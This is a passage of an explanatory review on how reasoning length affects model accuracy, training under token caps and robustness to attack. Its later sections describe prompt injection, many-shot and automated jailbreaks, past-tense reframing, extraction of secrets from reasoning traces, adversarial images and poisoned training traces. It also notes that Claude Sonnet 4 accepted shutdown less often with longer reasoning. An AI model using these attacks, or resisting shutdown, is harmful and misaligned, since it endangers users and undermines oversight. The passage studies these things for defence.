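| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 (at 64,000) | 27,320 → 6,220 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 (at 16,000) | 6,850 → 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 (at 16,000) | 6,850 → 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 (at 16,000) | 6,110 → 1,010 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 (at 16,000) | 6,110 → 1,970 |

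All 18 training runs showed the same reversal. Testing Qwen only at 4,000 tokens would suggest that training had made it far better, while testing it only at 64,000 would suggest the opposite. *L1* may show an earlier sign of the effect. When Aggarwal and Welleck fine-tuned their base model with a 4,000-token limit and no length instruction, its AIME 2024 score fell from 40.2% to 32.1%.

The untrained Qwen model hit the 4,000-token cap on every AIME attempt, but forcing it to answer recovered only about 9 points. Most of the 34.8-point gain at the cap therefore came from fitting more useful reasoning into the same number of tokens, rather than from finishing on time.

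The effect also isn't specific to mathematics training. Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 104 kinds of automatically generated reasoning puzzles. Qwen gained 31.1 points on AIME at 4,000 tokens and lost 25.0 at 64,000. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its cap but lost 10.6 at 16,000.

### Why a training cap has lasting effects

The proposed cause is that training scores unfinished attempts as wrong. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. Two reach the correct answer within the cap, and the other six would have reached it later. Under the advantage formula given earlier, the two short attempts get +1.73 and the six long ones get −0.58. Because reasoning that would succeed only after the cap never earns a reward, the model learns over many problems to favour approaches that finish early.

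To test this explanation, Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one part of Qwen's training at a time, with the cap at 8,000 tokens. They also tried two forms of imitation training, which trained the model on its own correct traces without reinforcement learning. The figures are again changes from the base model on AIME, this time from single training runs.

| Training | At 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 tokens |
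|---|---|---|
| Standard | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier problems | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Harder problems | +34.2 | −24.2 |
| Ignore unfinished attempts | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Penalise attempts that come close to the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Force an answer from unfinished attempts | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Remove a bias in how the algorithm weights long and short attempts | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Weak penalty for departing from the base model | +37.9 | −22.5 |
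| Strong penalty for departing from the base model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Imitate traces that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Imitate traces that software cut at 4,000 tokens | +9.3 | −38.4 |

The treatment of unfinished attempts made the largest difference. Ignoring them removed the direct penalty on long reasoning but helped little, probably because every attempt that could still earn a reward was short. Forcing an answer from them almost eliminated the loss at 64,000 tokens but also eliminated the gain at 8,000. When an interrupted attempt can still earn a reward, training does less to teach the model to finish early.

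The results for easier problems fit this account. Only 24% of the base model's responses to them exceeded 8,000 tokens, compared with 79% for the standard set. But the base model could already solve 92% of the easier problems, so it also had less to learn from them, which may partly explain the smaller change in both columns.

The two imitation experiments show that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the effect. Both used correct traces of about 4,000 tokens or fewer. In one set the model had finished by itself, and in the other the software had stopped it and forced an answer. At 64,000 tokens, the model trained on the first set scored 83.0% and the model trained on the second scored 40.4%. This gap is much larger than the reported uncertainty of about eight points on each score, but some of it may be due to difficulty, since traces that ran past 4,000 tokens probably came from harder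 problems.

No variant kept both the full gain at 8,000 tokens and the base model's accuracy at 64,000. The variant with the strong penalty for departing from the base model came closest to a compromise. Its gain at 8,000 tokens was 18 points smaller, but it recovered about 14 points of the accuracy lost at 64,000.

### Forcing the trained model to continue

Zavidnyi and colleagues tested whether training had only taught the model to stop early, in which case making it continue should restore the lost accuracy. They took the Qwen model trained at 4,000 tokens, deleted its answer and end-of-thinking marker, appended "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. With 64,000 tokens available, accuracy did not change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself.

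The test supports that conclusion only weakly. The extra reasoning averaged about 2,600 tokens on AIME, which brought the total to less than a third of the base model's 27,320. "Wait" also did little for most of the models in earlier studies, including ones with no obvious damage from a training cap. The experiment shows that this simple repair fails, but not whether the model has lost the ability to reason productively for 27,000 tokens.

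### Tasks that need less reasoning

On science and programming questions, shorter reasoning often saved many tokens with little loss in score. With 64,000 tokens available, the Qwen model trained under the 8,000-token cap scored only 2.2 points below its base model on GPQA-Diamond, while its average output fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 1.0 point lower and used 78% fewer tokens (8,310 instead of 38,320). Nemotron trained at 2,000 tokens gained 4.0 points on GPQA-Diamond. The tighter 4,000-token cap lowered Qwen's scores more, by about 9 points on each benchmark.

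The near tie in programming depends partly on how the evaluator scores unfinished attempts. The base model failed to finish 45% of its LiveCodeBench attempts even with 64,000 tokens, and these all counted as wrong. Forcing it to answer raised its score from 44.4% to 54.3%. The trained model still used far fewer tokens, but it would be about 11 points behind the base model with forced answers.

These experiments used small models and closely related training algorithms, so the effect may be weaker or absent in large commercial models. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training with several caps, telling the model which one applies, and keeping some long successful attempts in the training data.

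Another Qwen model was trained with a 4,000-token budget stated in every prompt, but this did not preserve its performance when it was allowed to think longer. With the statement removed and 64,000 tokens allowed, it averaged 5,600 tokens and scored 52.2%, compared with 76.1% for the base model. With the statement included, it used 2,500 tokens and scored 38.3%. Because the number never varied in training, the model could not learn that a different number called for a different length. L1's training did vary the number, but only up to 4,000 tokens, so neither experiment tests whether a model can learn to be brief on request and still benefit from a much larger budget.

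## Why extra reasoning can fail to help

The models trained under tight caps did badly on hard problems because they stopped too soon. A model with a looser cap can also fail by generating thousands of extra tokens without improving its answer. Attackers can cause this, as in nerd sniping, but it also happens with ordinary questions. If several problems share one token budget, tokens wasted on one are unavailable for the others.

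### Rechecking an answer already found

A reasoning model asked to add 2 and 3 may write hundreds of tokens (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*). In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models generated about 18 times more tokens on basic mathematics and were sometimes less accurate. Raising the effort level of GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models from low to high did not improve accuracy. But limiting the tokens of reasoning models lowered their accuracy by about 28%, so a tight cap removed useful reasoning as well as waste.

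*DoubtLess* (2026) counts the reasoning tokens that come after the correct answer first appears in a trace. Its method uses a small model to steer a larger one, and it removed many of Qwen3-32B's reasoning tokens without changing accuracy. Some of those tokens may still have been useful checks.

Rechecking can also make an answer worse. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes cases in which a model reached the correct answer, then switched to a longer line of reasoning that ended in a wrong one. This may be uncommon, since continued reasoning in the early-exit experiments by Mo and colleagues corrected mistakes far more often than it replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

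### Abandoning a promising approach

A model can produce a long reasoning trace and still abandon its best approach too early, which researchers sometimes call *underthinking*. For example, it might begin to factor an equation, write "alternatively", try a substitution, drop that too and finally guess, even though factoring would have worked in two more lines.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured abandoned work in traces from ten reasoning models. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to convert each trace into a graph of steps and mark the branches that the model had given up. They then calculated

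failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned branches / all steps.

In all ten models, traces for the same question were less often correct when a higher fraction of their steps belonged to abandoned branches. Feng and colleagues generated 64 attempts at each problem and used this fraction to choose one, which improved accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 10%. Removing the abandoned branches from traces that had led to wrong answers raised accuracy substantially. An abandoned branch therefore seems to influence the reasoning that follows it.

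These experiments are weaker evidence that models give up too early, because some abandoned branches are dead ends that the model was right to leave. The failed-step fraction doesn't distinguish these from approaches that needed two more lines to work.

### Pursuing a question that has no answer

Fan and colleagues tested models on questions that lacked a necessary piece of information. They took mathematics problems with exactly one valid answer and removed a premise from each, leaving it with no valid answer or several. They also wrote formulas with undefined variables and paired stories with unrelated questions, such as a story about cookies followed by a question about pencils. A good response points out the gap or asks for the missing information, and they counted either as abstaining.

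The table shows average response lengths for 582 school-level word problems, with and without the missing premise, and the share of incomplete problems on which each model abstained.

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, premise missing | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 (chat model) | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
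| 32B Qwen model distilled from R1 | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models used between 2.4 and 4.4 times as many tokens when a premise was missing, while the chat models used slightly fewer. On the formulas, where the missing premise should be obvious, R1 averaged 4,757 tokens and abstained 6% of the time, while GPT-4o averaged 338 tokens and abstained 70% of the time. When asked only for the value of *a*, R1 generated thousands of tokens before answering 2. But o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o on all four sets of questions, so long reasoning does not always prevent a model from recognising that a premise is missing.

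R1 often expressed doubt early and then continued. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o read the traces step by step and mark where they first questioned whether the problem was solvable. For the incomplete word problems, 95.5% of R1's traces did so. The traces averaged 54 steps, and the first doubt appeared at about the second step on average. R1 then reread the question, guessed what the user had meant and tried out assumptions. "Perhaps", "maybe" and "might" appeared about 45 times per trace, compared with about 4 for complete problems. The 95.5% may overstate how often R1 had identified the missing information, because expressing doubt is weaker than concluding that a problem has no answer.

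Fan and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning with too little constraint on length. A reward that compares the final answer with a known solution also gives no credit for abstaining. They showed that fine-tuning can spread the habit to another model. After training on 50 of R1's responses to the formulas, a 7-billion-parameter chat model wrote longer responses to the word problems and abstained less often. However, R1 had rarely abstained on those formulas, so the examples directly taught the chat model to answer unanswerable questions. The experiment does not show that ordinary reasoning traces would have the same effect.

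*DNR Bench* ("Don't Reason"; Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts that need only a brief reply. They include questions about documents that don't exist, sums with contradictory numbers and questions with too little information. Reasoning models generated up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, the benchmark's standard for how many are necessary. Telling the models how to handle such prompts reduced the ratio to between 2 and 20.

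One prompt describes a recipe that uses 200 mL of milk. The batter takes 60%, and the frosting and glaze split the remaining 80 mL equally, but the prompt also gives the frosting 70 mL, which contradicts the 40 mL it would get from an equal split. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 wrote early in its reasoning trace that this seemed confusing, then generated more than 29,000 tokens. When instructions were added to the prompt, it answered correctly within 2,760 tokens.

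The 70-fold figure comes from prompts that Bamgbose and colleagues designed to trigger long or incorrect reasoning, so it does not represent everyday use. GPT-4o's replies were short but often wrong. Without instructions, it correctly answered only 16% of the mathematics prompts and 42% of the unanswerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, used about 10 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Changing the effort level made little difference to gpt-oss-120b on the unanswerable questions, where it scored 12% at high effort and 14% at low.

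*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that performance stays flat or falls with more reasoning on tasks that depend heavily on factual knowledge. This is probably because reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

### Being drawn in by irrelevant details

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, told models that someone had an apple and an orange, inserted as many as five irrelevant mathematical statements or pieces of code, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always 2. On some of these tasks, accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, a pattern called *inverse scaling*.

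They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the *requested* tests, they asked for different thinking budgets or effort levels. In the *natural* tests, they mentioned no budget, sampled five responses to each question and compared accuracy from the shortest to the longest. Besides counting, the tasks included predicting students' grades from their habits and solving logic puzzles in which clues determine how to fill a grid. The table shows how three models' performance changed as reasoning grew longer.

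| Task | Test | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Requested | Near 100% to 85–90% | Stable | No similar fall |
| | Natural | Similar fall | Slight fall | 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting, code distractors | Requested | Near 100% to about 80% | Improved | No significant change |
| | Natural | Smaller fall | Improved with one distractor, unclear with more | No significant change |
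| Grade prediction, no examples | Requested | Worse | No clear trend | Partly worse |
| | Natural | No clear trend | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Logic puzzles | Requested | Better, then worse, then better | Mostly unclear | Worse |
| | Natural | Worse | Worse | Worse, with the steepest fall |

In the counting traces, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. OpenAI's o3 resisted most distractors, but when a trivial question resembled a famous problem such as the birthday paradox, it tended to apply the famous problem's complicated solution. Adding distractors to these questions improved its accuracy, apparently because they made the famous problem harder to recognise.

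When models predicted students' grades from their habits, study time was the most informative habit, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also became less accurate, while Qwen3-32B improved. Including 8 or 16 students with known grades in the prompt largely removed the effect.

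Gema and colleagues also asked models how they felt about being turned off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and barely changed for R1. Most of their other safety questions showed no clear trend.

These declines appeared on new tasks that Gema and colleagues built to find conditions under which longer reasoning does harm. They are not typical of mathematics in general, since accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on four standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one that adds irrelevant sentences.

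### Whether the effects persist in later tests

The effect of distractors has the best support from later work. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant material to eleven benchmarks covering document search, reasoning, safety and tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with an unrelated document and to 48.0 with a distractor written to resemble the question. With distractors present, accuracy also declined as reasoning traces grew longer. The models in the main comparison date from 2025, so the results may not apply to the newest models.

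Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. With unrelated documents in the prompt, a small Qwen model averaged 35.7 before training and 38.1 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Adding a reward for identifying the useful information in its trace raised the average to 55.5. When the distractors resembled the question, adding that reward raised the average only from 31.5 to 33.4.

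Larger models are not necessarily better at ignoring distraction. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) places stray instructions in reference text. With thinking turned off, larger Qwen3 models tended to do worse than smaller ones. Turning thinking on lowered the scores of models with up to about 32 billion parameters but could help larger ones. Those larger models also had a different architecture, so size may not fully explain the difference. Both studies concern distraction, so they do not show whether the declines in grade prediction and logic puzzles persist in newer models.

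### Separating length from difficulty

Long reasoning traces are often less accurate than short ones, but hard problems produce both long traces and errors. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 95% right, and uses 10,000 on hard problems and gets 40% right. If stopping at 5,000 tokens would reduce accuracy on the hard problems to 25%, the extra reasoning is helping, even though the long traces are less accurate than the short ones. Bamgbose and colleagues plot accuracy against length across different questions, so their graphs cannot show that length caused the errors.

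Comparing several attempts at the same problem controls for differences between problems. Feng and colleagues generated 16 traces for each of 498 mathematics and science questions, then subtracted each question's average length and accuracy before looking for a correlation. Shorter traces were still more accurate for most models, especially on harder mathematics questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length matters mainly on problems a model solves only some of the time. On these problems, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt, and lower for much shorter or longer attempts. Length made little difference on easy problems, or on the hardest ones, where accuracy was low at every length.

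Even on a single problem, an error can cause a long trace, because the model may write thousands of tokens trying to recover from it. This affects both Feng and colleagues' correlation and Gema and colleagues' natural tests, since the model determined the length of each attempt in both.

A stronger test assigns different amounts of reasoning to the same problem and compares the results, as in Gema and colleagues' requested tests and the earlier experiments that forced s1 and other models to continue. On the logic puzzles and on R1's counting with mathematical distractors, accuracy declined less in the requested tests than in the natural ones. Some of the natural decline may therefore come from attempts that had already gone wrong, although Gema and colleagues suggest that stating a budget may also discourage unfocused exploration. Opus 4 became less accurate on both counting tasks in both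 kinds of test, which is the clearest evidence that asking for more reasoning can do harm.

The experimenter also has to check that the length of the model's output actually changed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that raising a cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on 1,319 questions improved no answers and made one worse. But average use rose by only 2.9 tokens, so the comparison involved almost no extra reasoning. In a separate test, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none, because the lower cap had been cutting answers off.

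*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compares attempts at the same problems with and without a reasoning trace. Skipping the trace gave better results below about 3,000 tokens, but reasoning did better at about 3,500 tokens when the model had a single attempt.

A longer reasoning trace can contain wordier phrasing, more checking or more approaches to a problem. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) separated some of these differences by pairing traces from the same model that followed the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. In ordinary samples from one small Qwen model, longer traces tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.252), but this relationship almost disappeared when the plan was held constant.

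One comparison paired longer and shorter traces that shared a plan, using 13 reasoning models on MATH-500. The longer traces were on average only 0.5 percentage points less accurate, and for models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, they were 1.9 points more accurate. When the longer trace did better, its extra text more often contained checks, while restating or elaborating on a step made no difference. Because the plan was the same within each pair, the comparison does not test whether trying additional approaches helps or harms.

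## Whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack

Irrelevant text can mislead a reasoning model even when nobody added it on purpose. An attacker can choose the text and try many versions of it, perhaps to make the model reveal a password or send an email. Longer reasoning could help the model recognise that a passage is an instruction it should ignore, but it could also give the passage more opportunities to change the answer.

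### Early tests on o1-preview and o1-mini

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues measured how attack success changed as OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer. Newer models have replaced both, so the success rates they measured are a poor guide to current products. The experiments are still useful because they varied the attacker's resources as well as how long the model reasoned.

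In the simplest tests, the model had to add or multiply two numbers, or solve a competition problem. The prompt also contained a marked section that the model was told to ignore, where the attacker could write anything. The other tests used more realistic tasks.

| Task | Attacker's goal | What the attacker could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and competition mathematics | An answer of 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer | Examples in the prompt, automated attempts or optimisation steps |
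| Answering a factual question from a web page | Make the model output a chosen word | Instructions planted in the page |
| Following a clear rule from OpenAI's guidelines for its models | Make the model break the rule | Examples or automated attempts |
| Refusing requests for harmful information | Obtain the information | Examples or automated attempts |
| Classifying images | A wrong label | Nothing (the images were fixed) |

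A *many-shot* attack fills the prompt with examples in which a model has already done what the attacker wants. The automated attacker was a second language model. It proposed an attack, received a description of the result and tried again, up to 25 times. The most powerful attack required full access to the model's parameters. It replaced words with numerical inputs and optimised them until the model gave the desired answer. Commercial interfaces don't allow this, so the attack gives a rough upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

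Zaremba and colleagues varied test-time compute by requesting more or less reasoning, as a developer would to improve ordinary performance. They did not train the models against these attacks. The usual defence, *adversarial training*, trains a model on examples of attacks, so the developer has to anticipate them. Extra reasoning might also work against unanticipated attacks.

In the mathematical tests, longer many-shot attacks succeeded more often, but the success rate at any given length fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. Instructions planted in a web page also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough. The optimised inputs were harder to resist. More reasoning helped against them on nearly all tasks, but a large enough number of them still worked well at the highest levels of reasoning tested.

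In one published trace, the prompt contained 22 example multiplication problems, each answered with 42. The model considered following the pattern, then worked out that the examples were in the section it had to ignore. It multiplied 66 by 53 and correctly answered 3,498.

More reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then succeeded less often as reasoning increased further. The model had to solve the problem before it could multiply the answer by seven, which it probably couldn't do with too little reasoning. A low attack success rate at low levels of reasoning can therefore mean that the model was unable to do what the attacker wanted, rather than that it resisted the attack.

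### Rules that leave room for interpretation

The attacks' success rate fell towards zero mainly on tasks with an unambiguous rule. For example, 66 times 53 has one correct answer, and anyone can check whether the model has output the attacker's chosen word. Requests for harmful information are harder to judge, because the same facts may be acceptable in one context and forbidden in another.

Many-shot attacks obtained harmful information less than 5% of the time when the request was in the present tense, but up to 25% when it was in the past tense. More reasoning did not clearly reduce the past-tense rate. In one case, a request for help with plagiarism became a question about how people had plagiarised. The model described copying and poor paraphrasing in general terms. The automated grader counted this as a successful attack, although Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in the answer.

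The automated attacker exploited the same ambiguity. Early on, it usually removed any sign of bad intent and asked for general information on the subject. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a rule correctly, but the model will still answer if the rule permits the rewritten request.

Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute these results to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policies rather than to a weakness in the model. The examples they give support this, but they do not report regrading all the responses, so some of the successes may have been real violations.

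A separate test combined 35 known *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) with 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies. For each request, the score was the average quality of the worst 10% of responses. This score improved almost steadily with more reasoning. The jailbreaks were fixed, whereas the automated attacker could adapt to the model's replies and keep changing the request until an answer became acceptable.

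### Human attackers

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview violate its policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. They attacked it at five levels of requested effort. Zaremba and colleagues hid the level from them, randomised the order and rotated people between batches. At each level, the attackers continued until they had 20 successful prompts. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels, so each level received 80 transferred attacks.

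| Requested effort | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest, but levels 2 to 4 took almost the same number. With only 20 successes at each level, small differences may be due to chance. The top three levels were also nearly equal on transferred attacks, with a difference of two percentage points, or about two prompts out of 80.

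The transfer results probably exaggerate the benefit of longer reasoning, because every prompt transferred to level 1 had already worked at a higher level, while every prompt transferred to level 5 had worked only at lower levels. The number of attempts is a fairer comparison. It suggests that more reasoning made attacks harder without preventing them, since a person needed only about 23 attempts on average at the highest level.

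### Nerd sniping

The length of a model's reasoning varies greatly even when the requested effort stays the same. Zaremba and colleagues compared the longest 5% of reasoning traces with those of median length at each effort level. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the longest traces. They called this nerd sniping, because the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops.

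Requesting more effort can still reduce attack success on average, even though the longest traces at each effort level are the most vulnerable. Suppose that at medium effort, attacks succeed 5% of the time on a typical trace of 2,000 tokens and 12% of the time on the longest traces, which have around 15,000 tokens. At high effort, a typical trace might have 4,000 tokens, and attacks on it might succeed 3% of the time.

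As with accuracy on ordinary questions, this correlation does not show that longer reasoning caused the failures. A strong attack might confuse the model, causing both the long trace and the failure.

Attackers could still try to cause such traces deliberately. In some cases, the automated attacker found inputs that made the model reason unusually long about matters unrelated to its policies. Slowdown attacks use similar inputs to raise costs. In their summary for OpenAI's website, Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that they had imperfect control over how the models used compute, and suggest training models to use it more wisely.

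### When the attacker can read the trace

OpenAI hides the reasoning of its models, so these tests judged only the final output. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the attacker can also see the reasoning. They tested 12 openly available reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using budget forcing to set thinking budgets between 100 and 16,000 tokens.

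They measured *robustness*, the share of attacks a model resisted, in three settings. In the first, a document contained an instruction the model was supposed to ignore. In the second, the user tried to extract a secret key from the system prompt. In the third, the user directly requested harmful content. They scored the final answers first, then checked the traces for harmful or secret content. The table gives the examples they report, which come from different models.

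| Attack | Robustness of the final answer, from 100 to 16,000 tokens | Robustness of the trace over the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | About 35% to 75% (QwQ-32B) | About 90% to below 20% (14B Qwen model distilled from R1) |
| Extracting a secret | About 60% to 80% (QwQ-32B) | Down by roughly 60% (same distilled model) |
| Harmful request | Around 70% throughout (Qwen3-8B) | Down by 20% to 40% (several models) |

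The results for final answers broadly agree with those for o1. More reasoning helped when the prompt contained a clear instruction, such as to follow no instructions in the document, but made little difference to how models handled harmful requests. Some of the improvement may come from comparison with the smallest budget, since a limit of 100 tokens can cut a model off before its reasoning reaches the instruction.

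A simple calculation helps explain why the results for traces go the other way. Let p be the chance that any one token reveals something harmful, and T the number of tokens in the trace. The chance of at least one such token is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

If p is 0.0001, this comes to 9.5% for 1,000 tokens, 63% for 10,000 and 80% for 16,000, so a small risk at each step becomes large over a long trace.

The assumption that tokens are independent and equally risky is a simplification. A model that has written half of a password will probably write the rest, while one that has decided not to mention it may have almost no further risk of leaking it. Even without this assumption, extending a trace cannot remove what is already in it, so the chance that it contains a harmful token can only stay the same or rise, even if the model goes on to reject the attack.

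The practical harm therefore depends on the attacker's goal. Wu and colleagues note that someone using a prompt injection usually wants to change the model's output. If the model considers the planted instruction in its trace and then ignores it, that attacker gains little. An attacker who wants a secret key or dangerous instructions can read them in the trace, even if the final answer withholds them.

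Hiding the trace also offers less protection when a model can call tools before it finishes reasoning, because an unsafe call can do damage whatever the final answer is. Wu and colleagues tested whether planted instructions could trigger such calls inside the trace. When the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the robustness of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% to about 87%. The models weren't built to call tools while reasoning, so the researchers simulated this by telling them to write the calls in their traces. A commercial agent might behave differently.

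A determined attacker may also get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning. In a public competition that Wu and colleagues describe, participants extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The success rate was low, but one success may be enough if the reasoning contains something valuable.

### Reasoning about an input the model misreads

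Longer reasoning did much less against altered images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on a version of o1 that could process images succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. The attacks used small changes to the images, optimised against other models, to make the model misclassify objects.

McDonald and colleagues propose that extra compute helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. A model has to interpret its input correctly before it can follow an instruction such as "ignore the text in this section". If altered pixels make a ball look like a cube to the model, it may reason carefully from a false description. Their proposal could explain why reasoning worked better against text attacks made of ordinary words.

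They compared three related models that answer questions about images and differ in how much adversarial training they received. In one experiment, they increased test-time compute by repeating a security instruction in the prompt, and an attacker with access to the model's parameters repeatedly adjusted an image until the model gave a wrong answer. In another, they used a fixed set of 200 altered images to compare direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning.

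| Adversarial training | Steps needed to attack, no security instruction | Steps needed, instruction repeated five times | Accuracy on altered images, direct answer | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 | 62.0% | 73.0% |

In the first experiment, repeating the instruction made the extensively trained model much harder to attack and barely affected the untrained one. When the changes to the image were smaller, the lightly trained model also benefited, and the average number of steps rose from 18.8 to 27.2. This fits the hypothesis, because a smaller change leaves the image closer to the training data. But the extra compute went into reading a longer prompt rather than generating a longer reasoning trace.

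The second experiment tests reasoning more directly, but its support for the hypothesis is weaker. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points without adversarial training, 9.5 with light training and 11 with extensive training. Only the two trained models' gains met the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance, though the untrained model's gain would have met the more common 5% threshold. The differences between the gains are also small for a set of 200 images.

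In the clearest test of reasoning length, McDonald and colleagues used budget forcing to extend a 20-billion-parameter model's reasoning to thousands of tokens. The longer reasoning significantly improved accuracy on the altered images only after they had adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images. They do not recommend this training for every model because most of their tests used fairly small models and adversarial training can reduce performance on ordinary inputs.

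### Models trained on poisoned reasoning

An attacker who corrupts the training data can affect the reasoning itself. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered 10 of the 1,000 reasoning traces in the dataset used to train s1. They left the questions and final answers unchanged, so checking the answers would not reveal the attack. After fine-tuning on this data, the chat model Qwen2.5-14B recommended a fictional textbook in about 79% of its answers to questions about chemistry resources. It never did so on other topics, and its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks improved.

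Changing the thinking budget made little difference to the recommendations, which still appeared about 80% of the time. A second attack taught the model a false idea, which it repeated less often. This attack's success fell by 12% as the budget grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then rose again at 4,096 and above. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest the model began to correct itself but further reasoning reintroduced the error. The evaluation used only 100 questions, so chance could explain some of this fall and rise.

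In both cases, accuracy on ordinary benchmarks improved with a larger budget. A developer could conclude from those gains that longer reasoning had made the model more reliable, even though the planted recommendation appeared as often as before.

### Reasoning in attack detectors

Some developers use a separate model to check prompts for attacks. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested whether reasoning makes such detectors more accurate. They used 929 prompts, of which 159 were attacks and the rest came from ordinary use of public-service chatbots in Singapore. Many of the harmless prompts contained forceful instructions that could be mistaken for attacks.

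They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that were real attacks with the share of real attacks that it flagged. Turning on thinking lowered the F1 score of every model they compared. The Gemini and Claude models had a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, and the GPT models used low effort.

Even with thinking off, the detectors reasoned in their output before giving a final verdict. Le and colleagues required each one to identify the user's intent, assess the possible harm and criticise its own draft verdict. The comparison therefore shows that a hidden trace did not improve on this written reasoning, but not how a detector would perform with neither kind of reasoning or with a much larger thinking budget.

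### Thinking on and off in newer models

Results for newer models are mixed, and most compare thinking turned on with thinking turned off rather than several levels of effort. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports figures from the May 2026 *system card* for Claude Opus 4.8, the developer's report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. With thinking on and no additional safeguards, attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts. With safeguards, the rate was 0.5% with thinking on, and zero across 129 test environments with thinking off. This half-point difference is weak evidence that thinking did harm, and the safeguards had a far larger effect.

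*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists how often attacks succeeded against agents that operate a computer. The rates for Mythos Preview were 0.43% with extended thinking and 0.39% without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they were 12.0% and 14.4%. Thinking appears to have helped Sonnet 4.6 slightly and made almost no difference to Mythos Preview. The summary gives two conflicting figures for another Mythos Preview result, so these small differences are uncertain.

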